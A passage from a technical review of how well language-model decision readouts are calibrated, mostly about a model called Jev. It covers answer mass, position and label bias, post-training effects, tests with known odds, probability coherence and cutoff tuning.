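| "Yes" and "No" only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Also lower-case spellings | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Also full sentences, by their meaning | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

All three rows describe the same model and prompt. The usual readout is "yes" with a probability of 0.75, although 55% of the model's written answers would mean "no". Tang and Zheng cite earlier findings of such mismatches between the first token and the written answer in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests.

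A low total probability on the allowed answers, such as the 0.40 here, is a useful warning sign. The *AnyJev Technical Report*, which describes a label readout for open models developed at Nokia and elsewhere, calls this total the answer mass. With a suitable prompt, it can be close to 1. The median was at least 0.995 for every model on the report's main benchmark. The answer mass can also vary a lot between questions. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the median for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B was 0.968, but the mass was below 0.8 on 9.2% of calls. This happened on 29.8% of calls for one of the four kinds of question, and never for questions with a list of options.

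Low answer mass is easy to miss because the rescaled probabilities still add up to one. The AnyJev researchers found that a formatting fault in their prompt for the model gpt-oss-20b had reduced the mass to 0.000, yet the answers still looked plausible. The prompt ended at a point where the model would have written something other than an answer.

Better prompts can remove much of this problem. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) number the options and start the model's reply with "Best answer: [", so that the natural continuation is a number and a closing bracket. On JevBench, a public test set for decision models, their readout of an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B and the model's written answers were each right on 81.4% of 231 questions. According to Tang and Zheng, the image readout that Zhou, Yang and Zhao tested in *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026) gave the same choice as the written answer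 whenever the written answer was valid.

The readout is conditional on the list of options, even when the answer mass is 1. *From Text Decisions to Pixels* points out that it is not the probability that the chosen answer is correct "among all conceivable alternatives". For example, if someone sends a job application to a support desk and the only options are "billing" and "technical", the two probabilities add up to 1 although neither option is right.

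If the model has to write out an option's name, an option with a long or unusual name also gets less probability than an equally good one with a short, common name. Single letters avoid this, but there are only 26 of them. Li and Wagle use numbers instead, which have no such limit. They add the log probabilities of the digits and the closing bracket. Including the bracket distinguishes option 1 from options such as 12, which start with the same digit. The choice between letters and numbers seems to make little difference to quality. With Gemma 4 31B, *Releasing the Inner Jev* reports a capability score of 80.5 for numbers and 79.6 for letters.

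Option names that already carry a meaning can do more harm. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which Sun and colleagues swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two options but left the definitions in place. Jev's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581 because its probabilities followed the names rather than the definitions. A developer who names an option "no" and defines it as "the payment may go ahead" risks the same error.

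### Correcting for position and label bias

The order of the options can also change the answer. The AnyJev researchers gave eleven models two tasks with 20 options each, one on banking requests and one on newsgroup posts. When they reversed the list, the answer changed on 33% of items on average.

AnyJev corrects for the effect of an option's position by rotating the list. With K options, it runs the model K times, so that every option appears once in every position, and averages each option's log probabilities. Suppose an option's logit is the sum of a content term and a position term. Over a full set of rotations, the position terms add up to the same total for every option, and rescaling the probabilities removes that total.

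A model choosing between two options might give "billing" a probability of 0.80 when it is listed first and 0.50 when it is listed second. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging them on the logarithmic scale gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. If the bias is additive on this scale, that is exactly the probability the model would have given without it. Averaging the two probabilities directly gives 0.65, which is slightly too low.

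In the experiments, rotation reduced the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed from 33% to 14% on the banking task and from 33% to 18% on the newsgroup task. Accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points, respectively. The remaining changes show that real position bias is not purely additive. They may arise partly because rotation hardly changes which options are next to each other. Rotating twenty options takes twenty runs of the model, although AnyJev can often stop earlier when one option is far enough ahead.

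The other correction is for labels that a model favours whatever the input. AnyJev averages the readout over many unlabelled inputs and divides each new readout by that average, raised to the power 0.75 to remove only part of the model's preference. If "Yes" gets 0.70 on average, a readout of 0.75 for "Yes" becomes about 0.61 after the values for "Yes" and "No" are rescaled to sum to 1. But if 70% of customers really are entitled to refunds, the average of 0.70 is correct, and the correction removes accurate information about the base rate. According to the report, the correction lowers accuracy when some labels are much more common than others.

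Neither correction improves calibration much. Together, they reduced the calibration error from 0.251 to 0.223 on the banking task, but on the newsgroup task the error rose slightly, from 0.276 to 0.285. A readout can therefore be nearly free of order effects and still be far too confident. Temperature scaling then reduced the error to 0.088 on the banking task and 0.099 on the newsgroup task. AnyJev fits the temperature on 100 to 500 labelled examples of the same question.

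### Early measurements, 2020 to 2022

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to answers matched how often those answers were right. The questions were either multiple-choice or answered by a passage in a given text. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, though fine-tuning and temperature scaling helped.

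In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer arithmetic questions and state its confidence in each answer. The target confidence was how often GPT-3 had been right on questions of the same type. After training on addition and subtraction, the model remained moderately well calibrated on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers. This was early evidence that calibration can carry over to harder questions, but all the questions were arithmetic.

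Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of questions in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. On new tasks, these predictions still helped somewhat to identify the questions a model could answer, but they were poorly calibrated.

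The account of training given above may explain why lettered options in an ordinary multiple-choice format gave good results, much better than those from a less familiar format. Text on the internet includes many exam questions with their answer keys, and on such text the next-token loss is lowest when the probability a model gives each answer matches how often that answer is correct. The study didn't test this explanation.

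### How post-training changes the probabilities

Post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and give good answers, can worsen its calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, looked badly overconfident. Setting the temperature to 2.5 for all their tests largely corrected the overconfidence, so the model's probabilities still contained most of the information about which answers were doubtful.

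The more recent *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* compared two kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the second, the model reasons in text and gets a reward if a program can confirm its final answer. Reinforcement learning improved performance more but made the models extremely overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on data from a different distribution. This is expected from the scoring rules, since fine-tuning uses log loss on the right answer, while the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

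The researchers traced the overconfidence to the token that contains the model's decision. By the time the model writes this token, it has already reached a conclusion in its reasoning, and the token repeats it. Suppose that seven out of ten attempts at a question would end in "yes" and three in "no". In each attempt, the probability of the decision token would be close to 1, so a user who looks at one attempt would not see the 70%. Asking the question ten times would reveal the split, but would take ten times as much computation. The researchers instead added a term to the training objective that adjusts the probability of the decision token. This reduced ECE by up to 9 percentage points and maintained accuracy.

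Another approach rewards the confidence that the model states. In *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, MIT EECS describes a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, which reduces overconfidence without giving up accuracy. The reward is one point for a right answer minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence q. If the chosen answer is right with probability r, the expected reward works out as

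r − (q − r)² − r(1 − r) = r² − (q − r)².

The best confidence to state is therefore q = r, which gives an expected reward of r². This is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the Brier penalty never makes a worse answer more attractive. With log loss instead, a worse answer could have a higher expected reward. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, would earn an expected 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31.

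Fine-tuning on one kind of question can also damage calibration on another. Li and Wagle trained Qwen3.5-4B to classify customer messages by what the customer wanted. Its accuracy on 77 kinds of banking request rose by 7.7 percentage points, but on JevBench its accuracy fell by 6.5 points and its ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.134. When the training mix also included reasoning tasks and long documents, the ECE rose only to 0.070. Every mix they report improved the calibration of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which started with an ECE of 0.278.

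Current open models differ widely in calibration before any recalibration. On a large collection of public datasets, Deußer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.063 for the option probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B and 0.208 for those of the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Gemma's average top probability was 0.936, and its accuracy was 72.8%. The gap between them is also 0.208, so Gemma was overconfident at practically every level of confidence. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that option probabilities are well calibrated or that they are poorly calibrated.

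### Comparisons of readouts on the same base model

A decision model may perform well because of a better base model, its training data or a special way of reading out probabilities. To separate the effect of the readout from the other two, researchers have to change only the readout. Several groups did so in autumn 2026.

Tang and Zheng describe two such experiments. In one, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-4B to screen phone calls for scams. One version had a typed readout trained for the decision. The other was trained to write its answer, and they then took a label readout from it. In the other experiment, Yu and Yao trained a dedicated output layer for decisions about images and compared it with the model's ordinary output layer. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Rastogi and Saravia (2026) trained five readouts on Qwen3-0.6B with the same 15 public datasets. *TrialJev*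 (2026), which presents a model that judges whether patients are eligible for clinical trials, compared the model's own scoring method with a readout of the letters A and B.

| Comparison | Measure | Dedicated readout | Label readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | AUC | 0.972 | 0.950 |
| Ren and colleagues | ECE after temperature scaling | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Yu and Yao | Accuracy | 0.761 | 0.761 |
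| *TrialJev*, 0.8 billion parameters | AUC | 0.582 | 0.567 |
| *TrialJev*, 0.8 billion parameters | ECE | 0.077 | 0.070 |

In Rastogi and Saravia's experiment, all five readouts had an accuracy between 81.3% and 82.0%. The largest added 27 million parameters. A much simpler one, which only measures how similar the model's internal representations of the question and each option are, added half a million and did as well. An ordinary label readout, which adds no parameters, was in the same range. Increasing the base model's size from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 4 percentage points on held-back questions from the training datasets and by 11 points on datasets not used in training.

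These experiments make it unlikely that a special readout by itself explains much of a decision model's accuracy. The evidence about calibration is weaker. Ren and colleagues found equal ECEs after temperature scaling, which may have removed a difference between the raw probabilities. Both small *TrialJev* models were less accurate than a rule that calls every patient eligible, so their low ECEs are not a reason to use them. A larger version with 9 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.862.

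A dedicated output layer can even hurt performance. Yu and Yao's layer had a fixed number of slots, and after training on questions with at most four options, it did much worse on questions with eight. They replaced it with the ordinary output layer.

An open model can also do well without special training. Li and Wagle's readout of the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B was right on 81.4% of JevBench questions, with an ECE of 0.057. Two other systems built on the same model had similar results. SemIf, which reads the letters of the options without any training, was right on 80.5% with an ECE of 0.061, and Reflex 4B, which its developer had fine-tuned for decisions, was right on 79.7% with an ECE of 0.070. With 231 questions, such small differences could easily be due to chance. A label readout still needs a capable base model, since Li and Wagle's untrained readout of Qwen3-0.6B had an accuracy of only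 56.7% and an ECE of 0.278.

Nobody outside TypeSafe can run the same kind of comparison on Jev, because its training method, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD), is unpublished. Almeida contrasts RLCD with training that rewards responses that people like or that a program can verify. The name suggests that the reward is a proper scoring rule, and some open decision models train on a mixture of log loss and Brier score, but Jev's reward is unknown. Tang and Zheng report that a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with a third-party imitation of RLCD scored about eight points higher than its base model on a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally. Larger models without such training scored higher still.

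Publishing the reward would answer only part of the question, because a scoring rule rewards a model for reporting true rates on the training questions, which are also unpublished. Denney and DiGiuseppe write that whatever calibration RLCD achieves, "it achieves on TypeSafe's training data."

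## Tests in which the correct probability is known

When the prompt determines the odds, as with a draw from a bag of coloured balls, researchers can check a model's probability on a single question. On ordinary questions they see only outcomes, so they need many cases with the same score to check whether that score is calibrated. Other tests ask a model several related questions about one case, where the correct probabilities may be unknown but the rules of probability still constrain how the answers relate to each other.

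### Marbles, coins and dice

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave twelve language models unfinished sentences and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the next word. In one sentence, someone draws a marble blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model must supply its colour. The correct probability for "red" is 99/197, or about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Other prompts used short stories, such as lightning striking a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, or asked for a whole number drawn uniformly at random from an interval. To get a word's probability, the researchers added the probabilities of its common spellings, which for "red" were "red" and "Red", each with and without a space in front.

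On the marble questions, GPT-4o was off by about 28 percentage points on average. A rule that always gives 70% to the more common colour was off by about 11 points and did better than all twelve models on both the marbles and the stories.

Part of this gap may come from models concentrating probability on a best guess, as Wagner and Abend describe, rather than from a mistaken belief. But the chat models had instructions to match the numbers, and some errors make no sense even as best guesses. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, although white was more common in about half of them.

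Newer models behave similarly. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model for the result of ten chance events, five times each. When told to roll a fair die, GPT-4.1 answered "4" every time, with an average token probability of 0.92. For a fair coin, it gave "heads" a probability of 0.999. Both models could state the correct odds in conversation, so the token probability of a sampled outcome does not reliably show whether a model can work out the odds.

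Training can change this behaviour. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned twelve models to draw random numbers from 24 families of distributions. On 12 families left out of training, the sampling error typically fell by a factor of two to four, though some models got worse at arithmetic.

### Jev on problems with known odds

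A decision model is supposed to return the odds themselves, not just a best guess. Porcedda built the Sys1Cal-v1 dataset to test this. A random generator picks the probability of a proposition A, and a template then produces a state from which that probability follows. The state may give the probability outright or as counts, or it may require a calculation, such as a compound or conditional probability, Bayes' rule, or a series of Bayesian updates. Most problems appear in several equivalent versions. For example, a collection may hold 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs", or 80,000 and 20,000, and the probability that a random object is a zor is 0.8 in both cases. The dataset has 365 items based on 92 problems.

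Porcedda sent each item to Jev as all three of its question types. The yes/no question (Noul) asks for the probability that A is true. The Choice question offers "True" and "False". The Score question has ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true", spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and the average level is used as the probability. Jev's answers vary slightly between identical requests, so Porcedda sent each request ten times and averaged the results. The overlap is 1 minus the absolute difference between this average and the true probability, so an answer of 0.7 to a question with a true probability of 0.8 has an overlap of 0.9.

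| Model and question type | Average overlap | Average difference between equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, yes/no | 0.918 | 0.044 |
| Jev, Score | 0.886 | 0.066 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.764 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, Choice | 0.629 | 0.117 |

These figures look better than they are, because always answering 0.5 would give an average overlap of 0.75 if the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with that baseline, Jev's yes/no answers are informative and fairly accurate, with an average error of 8 percentage points. Its Choice answers are hardly better than a constant answer, and SemIf, the label readout of an open model, does worse than a constant answer.

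Jev's Choice answers lean towards "True". On a curve that Porcedda fitted to the results, Choice returns about 0.30 where Score returns 0.2, 0.63 where Score returns 0.4, and 0.93 where Score returns 0.7. The pattern above 0.5 is roughly what we would expect if Jev partly treated the question as a request for the better option. That can't explain the 0.63, which favours the less likely option.

Porcedda suggests that Jev has a third answer, "uncertain", which Choice leaves out. In the example with a Score of 0.4, the model might give 0.40 to true, 0.37 to uncertain and 0.23 to false. Dropping the middle value and rescaling gives true a probability of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.23), or about 0.63. Reversing the fitted curve raises the average overlap of Choice answers from 0.764 to 0.880. This correction is useful, but it is weak evidence for a hidden third answer, because any increasing curve of the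 same shape would correct the probabilities equally well. Porcedda does not claim to know how Jev works internally.

The paper also reports an overlap of 0.931 for a version that keeps "uncertain" and returns a range, here from 0.40 to 0.77. This figure isn't comparable with the others, because any true probability inside the range counts as a perfect match, so a range from 0 to 1 would always score 1. The ranges are 0.29 wide on average.

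Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Decision*, later used questions with more varied outcomes. They wrote 96 cases about dice, hidden states, card-like draws and puzzles, and calculated the exact distribution for each. They compared Jev with their own 4-billion-parameter model. Jev's expected Brier score was 0.595. Their model's was 0.628 before temperature scaling and 0.550 after it, with the temperature fitted on other data. Much of each score is unavoidable because the outcomes are random. This version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all options, so even a perfect forecast for a fair die gets 0.83.

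One case is the Monty Hall problem. A player picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door, which is empty. The prize is behind the player's door with probability 1/3 and behind the remaining door with probability 2/3. Jev returned 0.18 and 0.82, which gave the remaining door too high a probability. The rival model returned 0.35 and 0.65 before temperature scaling and 0.42 and 0.58 after. Temperature scaling helped on average but made this answer worse.

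Zhu and colleagues also report a lower ECE for their calibrated model (0.089) than for Jev (0.130). That comparison is unreliable because for Jev they used the "confidence" field instead of the top probability. In the Monty Hall case, the confidence field was 0.63 and the top probability was 0.82.

### Consistency between related questions

Probabilities are coherent if they satisfy the rules of probability, which can be checked without knowing the outcome. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a parcel will arrive today and 0.6 that it won't. At least one of these must be wrong, because they should sum to 1. If someone bought a bet on each outcome at these prices, and a winning bet returned 1, they would pay 1.30 and get back exactly 1 whether or not the parcel arrived. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets at the prices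 they imply guarantees a loss.

*Beyond Calibration* tested Jev's coherence on 160 items, each with three possible labels, of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise: entailment, neutral or contradiction. The other 60 concern what medical abstracts conclude. The researchers asked ten questions about each item. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth question was which of the three labels applies. They also tested the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B with a label readout.

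| What coherence requires | Jev's average violation | Qwen's average violation |
|---|---|---|
| "Is X" and "is not X" sum to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "Is X" and "is Y or Z" sum to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| "Is X", "is Y" and "is Z" sum to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Is Y or Z" equals "is Y" plus "is Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Is not X" equals "is Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| "Is X" equals the probability of X in the Choice question | 0.091 | 0.131 |

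"Is Y" also can't be more probable than "is not X", since the first implies the second. Jev broke this rule or its counterpart for "is Y or Z" by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen did so in 14.5%.

Jev's answers broke every rule, though usually by less than Qwen's. Chance variation between calls explains little of this, because a coherent model whose answers varied as much as Jev's would break the first rule by about 0.013. Sensitivity to wording may explain more, since the test used only one phrasing for each kind of question.

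Qwen's violations also depend on how its probabilities are obtained. On the 480 pairs of "is X" and "is not X", the label readout favoured "no" for both statements 196 times. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities instead, the average violation fell from 0.293 to 0.122, and when it favoured the same answer for both statements, that answer was more often "yes".

Users of Jev can run into problems when a program mixes question types. Suppose it asks a separate yes/no question for each of three labels and treats the probabilities of yes as a distribution. In this test, those probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Dividing each by the total makes them add up to 1, but the rescaled values still differed from the Choice probabilities by 0.096 on average. A cutoff tuned on one question type may therefore be wrong for another.

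In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. They asked fifteen language models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Buying a third of a bet on each range and selling a third of a bet on the combined range earns 0.011 whatever the stock does. The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold.

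### Coherent probabilities that are wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. A model can also be coherent and calibrated without being useful. On the three-label items, answering 1/3 to every "is X" and 2/3 to every "is not X" is coherent and matches the overall frequencies, but the answers give no information about any particular item.

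Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose half the claims in a set are true. A model answers 0.5 when asked whether a claim is true, but always answers correctly, with 0 or 1, when asked whether it is false. Its answers to each type of question are perfectly calibrated, yet the two answers for every claim add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

Some violations prove miscalibration. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so one third of the "is X" statements are true. Jev gave them an average probability of 0.380, which is 0.047 too high on this set of questions. We can calculate this error without knowing which label is correct for each item. However, the check only detects errors in the average, which can still be correct if a model's probabilities are too high on some items and too low on others.

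In practice, more coherent models are often more accurate. Across the fifteen models that forecast stock returns, the rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a hundredfold difference in coherence came with a small difference in accuracy.

### Renaming the options

*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also counted how often a model changed its decision in the experiment where swapping the names "yes" and "no" lowered Jev's AUC. In one kind of question, "no" meant that nobody needed to inspect a software agent's run, and "yes" meant that a person should. The swap reversed these meanings, and the prompt stated the new ones. A model that follows the definitions should therefore make the same decision as before but return the other name.

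Jev chose a different definition on 32.5% of 1,200 questions when the names "yes" and "no" were swapped. Whenever the decision changes, at least one of the two answers must be wrong. The same swap changed 2.1% of Jev's decisions with the names "0" and "1", and 2.0% with random strings such as "xg6a6". Repeating an identical request changed at most 1.3%. The open-weight decision model Laya changed 76.9% of its decisions with "yes" and "no" and 6.5% with "0" and "1".

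Using neutral names and putting the meaning into the definitions may not solve the problem for every model or question. On questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the original names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56% to 28%. Sun and colleagues did not run that test on Jev.

### From dice to support tickets

If a model fails a test with known probabilities, its own probabilities aren't right on every question, but they may still be right on a particular company's questions. For example, Jev's Choice answers were its worst on Sys1Cal-v1, but Deußer and colleagues found them well calibrated on public datasets. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) cites another synthetic benchmark, by Sharma and colleagues, on which Jev was systematically underconfident and sensitive to wording.

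Dice problems and support tickets also require different skills, so a model can be good at either and bad at the other. In a dice problem, the model is given the odds and only has to do the arithmetic. With a support ticket, it has to estimate from the text how often such a customer turns out to be entitled to a refund.

Known-odds tests are most relevant when a user puts numbers into the prompt. If an office tells Jev that 5% of its mail is spam, Jev has to combine this figure with the text of each email, which is a Bayes' rule problem. Sys1Cal-v1 contains such problems, but the state supplies every number. In the office, Jev would also have to estimate how much more likely the text is to appear in spam than in ordinary mail.

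## Audits of decision models on labelled questions

Between 19 and 24 September 2026, researchers posted 28 papers on Jev and similar decision models. Tang and Zheng read all of them for their evidence audit. Twenty-two tested Jev, five built other decision models, and one surveyed public software that uses Jev. Tang and Zheng concluded that Jev's probabilities often rank cases usefully but are inconsistently calibrated, so users need to check calibration for each model and workload.

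A pooled result can hide this. In one of the 28 papers, Ruoqi Guo and colleagues used Jev to detect alignment failures in AI systems. With all benchmarks pooled, the ECE was 0.047, but the median ECE on a single benchmark was 0.168. Jev's average probability differed from the base rate on each benchmark, and these errors partly cancelled in the pool. In another of the papers, Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev on social science annotation. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the stated confidence of most language models but worse than that of the best three, and some cheap models overtook it once a single temperature was fitted to their confidence. On one task about empathy, Jev was highly confident although it did little better than guessing from the base rate.

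Tang and Zheng also drew up a 14-item checklist for future evaluations, and three of the items concern calibration. Researchers who use a model's probabilities or call them calibrated should measure the calibration, which 13 of the 17 papers to which this applied did. Those who accept answers above a confidence threshold should fit the threshold on separate data or fix it in advance. All seven papers that clearly reported how they set the threshold had done so, and three were unclear. Researchers should also report accuracy among the most confident answers for each task, but Tang and Zheng could not score this item reliably.

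### Calibration by question form

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, with 346,009 requests that cost less than $10 in total. The questions, in more than 200 language varieties, covered material such as film reviews, banking requests, school exams, toxic messages and contract clauses. The researchers wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 separate examples and then froze it. They sent the same requests to two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and took label readouts. The median answer mass was at least 0.997 for both models, so rescaling changed their probabilities very little.

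The results depend strongly on the form of the question. In this table, a multi-label question is one of several yes/no questions about the same text, with a separate question for each label that might apply.

| Question form | Jev's average probability of "yes" | Share of "yes" in the labels | ECE, Jev | ECE, Qwen | ECE, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | – | – | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
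| Single yes/no | 0.465 | 0.518 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Multi-label yes/no | 0.209 | 0.041 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

**Choice questions.** Jev's Choice probabilities were well calibrated over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets. Three large datasets supplied 63% of these answers, but the median ECE across datasets was also low, at 0.028. The unweighted mean was 0.061 because a few datasets had much higher ECEs. Where Jev was miscalibrated, it was almost always overconfident, and its average top probability exceeded its accuracy on 20 of the 22 datasets.

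The worst result was on Emotion, a dataset of short messages, where the ECE was 0.279 and the accuracy was 58.5%. Its labels come from hashtags and are noisy, which limits the accuracy any model can reach, but a model calibrated on them would have correspondingly lower confidence.

Jev's lead over Qwen comes mainly from the large multilingual datasets. When each of the 33 datasets with Choice or yes/no questions counts equally, the average ECE is 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. Denney and DiGiuseppe found something similar on their eight political science reading tasks with categorical human labels. Jev had a lower calibration error than the token probabilities of GPT-6 Luna on all eight, but did not consistently beat Qwen3.8-27B. A label readout of a good open model can therefore be about as well calibrated as a model sold for its calibration.

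Results on public datasets may also overstate Jev's performance. On the widely used exam benchmark MMLU, Jev correctly answered 94.3% of questions in subjects that need calculation and 91.3% of questions in other subjects. Both open models did worse on the calculation subjects than on the others, and TypeSafe itself lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, though they can't confirm it. If it did, Jev's calibration probably looks better on MMLU than it would on a company's own questions.

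**Single yes/no questions.** On eight datasets with one yes/no question per text, Jev's probabilities of "yes" were slightly too low, so many texts for which the right answer was "yes" scored below 0.5. In a set of 116 messages, some of which contained hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model, Jev raised no false alarms at a cutoff of 0.5 but caught only half of the attacks. Its AUC there was 0.982, which means it ranked the messages nearly perfectly and missed attacks because the cutoff was too high.

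The average error is again small, but the errors on some datasets are large. In one dataset, the task is to judge whether clauses in German consumer contracts are void. Only 4.9% of the clauses are, and Jev's ECE was 0.264. Probabilities that are too low can contribute at most 0.049 to the ECE, so most of it must come from probabilities that are too high.

Jev answered "yes" far too often on multi-label questions. One dataset has 28 possible emotions, and Deußer and colleagues asked a separate yes/no question about each. Over all 28 questions, the averages in the table would imply almost six emotions per text instead of about one.

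Jev answers each question in a request independently, so, as Deußer and colleagues point out, it has no information that usually only one or two of the 28 emotions apply. Such a model need not overcount, because if it gave each emotion a probability equal to its true rate, the total would be right on average. But that requires a good estimate of the base rate, which a bare question such as "Does this text express pride?" doesn't provide.

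In the datasets with a single yes/no question, about half of the right answers were "yes". If Jev treats every yes/no question as though it came from such a dataset, its probabilities for "yes" will be too high when "yes" is rare, as in the earlier office spam filter example. The two open models overcounted too, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

Asking one Choice question instead forces the probabilities to sum to one, but it only suits texts with a single label and isn't always better calibrated. Tang and Zheng cite a study that simulated a population's answers, in which separate yes/no questions rescaled to sum to one were much better calibrated than a Choice question. The probabilities can also depend on how finely a user divides the options. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a test on three datasets in which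 Jev's answers about broad categories disagreed with its answers about the finer labels inside them. The average disagreement was between 0.219 and 0.349 in total variation, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any group of options.

### Moving the cutoff

A user who only needs yes/no decisions can leave the probabilities as they are and move the cutoff. Deußer and colleagues chose a cutoff for each question on 1,000 labelled examples and tested it on new ones. They measured the result by F1, which rewards a classifier for finding the true cases without flagging too many others:

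F1 = 2 × true cases flagged / (all cases flagged + all true cases).

On a dataset of potentially unfair clauses in terms of service, the new cutoffs raised Jev's F1 from 0.499 to 0.748 and Qwen's from 0.582 to 0.757, which removed most of the lead Qwen had at the standard cutoff of 0.5. On the 28 emotions, Jev's average F1 per label rose from 0.243 to 0.353. The median cutoff there was 0.86, as one would expect if the probabilities were much too high.

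Changing the cutoff doesn't improve a poor ranking. Jev's AUC on the German contract clauses was 0.784, and the best cutoff on the labelled examples was already 0.5, so F1 stayed at 0.204. Cutoffs chosen on 1,000 examples also don't always work as well on new ones. Qwen's F1 for detecting attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules fell slightly, from 0.743 to 0.726.

### Decisions in sequence

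Deußer and colleagues also had Jev play games in which it chose one action at a time. At blackjack, where the visible cards determine the best move, its probabilities were informative. When its top probability was at least 0.9, it chose the optimal action in 99.9% of 3,167 decisions. When its top probability was below 0.6, it was underconfident, choosing the optimal action in 72.7% of 1,926 decisions.

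In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into holes, Jev chose an optimal move only 29.9% of the time. Its average top probability was 0.70 when it was right and 0.69 when it was wrong. Both games used Choice questions, the form on which Jev had done best. The failure largely disappeared when each option listed where the move could land, which suggests that Jev had trouble working out the consequences of moves from the rules.

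### Search results and a correction from another year

In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether Jev's probabilities of relevance match human judgments of search results. They used data from TREC, a programme for evaluating search systems, in which assessors grade how well a passage answers a query. The four grades are irrelevant, related without answering the query, highly relevant and perfectly relevant, and only the top two count as relevant. The researchers gave Jev the assessors' definitions of these grades as a Score question with four levels, then added its probabilities for the top two levels to get its probability of relevance.

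The researchers fitted Platt scaling on 2,257 query–passage pairs from 2019 (DL19). They then applied it unchanged to 2,859 pairs from 2020 (DL20) and 2,786 pairs from 2021 (DL21). DL20 has new queries on the same collection of passages, and DL21 has new queries on a new collection.

Before the correction, Jev was badly overconfident. Of the DL21 pairs it scored above 0.9, only 66% were relevant. The figure was 64% for FLAN-UL2, an older open language model, and 42% for MiniLM, a small model built to rank search results.

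Jev also returned a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of the DL21 pairs, and 158 of these were wrong. Log loss is infinite for such errors, so the researchers limited all probabilities to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. Each of the 158 errors then has a loss of 13.8, and together they account for about 60% of Jev's log loss of 1.315.

| Jev tested on | Brier score, before and after | Log loss, before and after | ECE, before and after |
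|---|---|---|---|
| DL20 | 0.185, 0.123 | 1.096, 0.410 | 0.198, 0.118 |
| DL21 | 0.213, 0.147 | 1.315, 0.478 | 0.211, 0.100 |
| Four other collections | 0.197, 0.214 | 1.044, 0.654 | 0.175, 0.206 |

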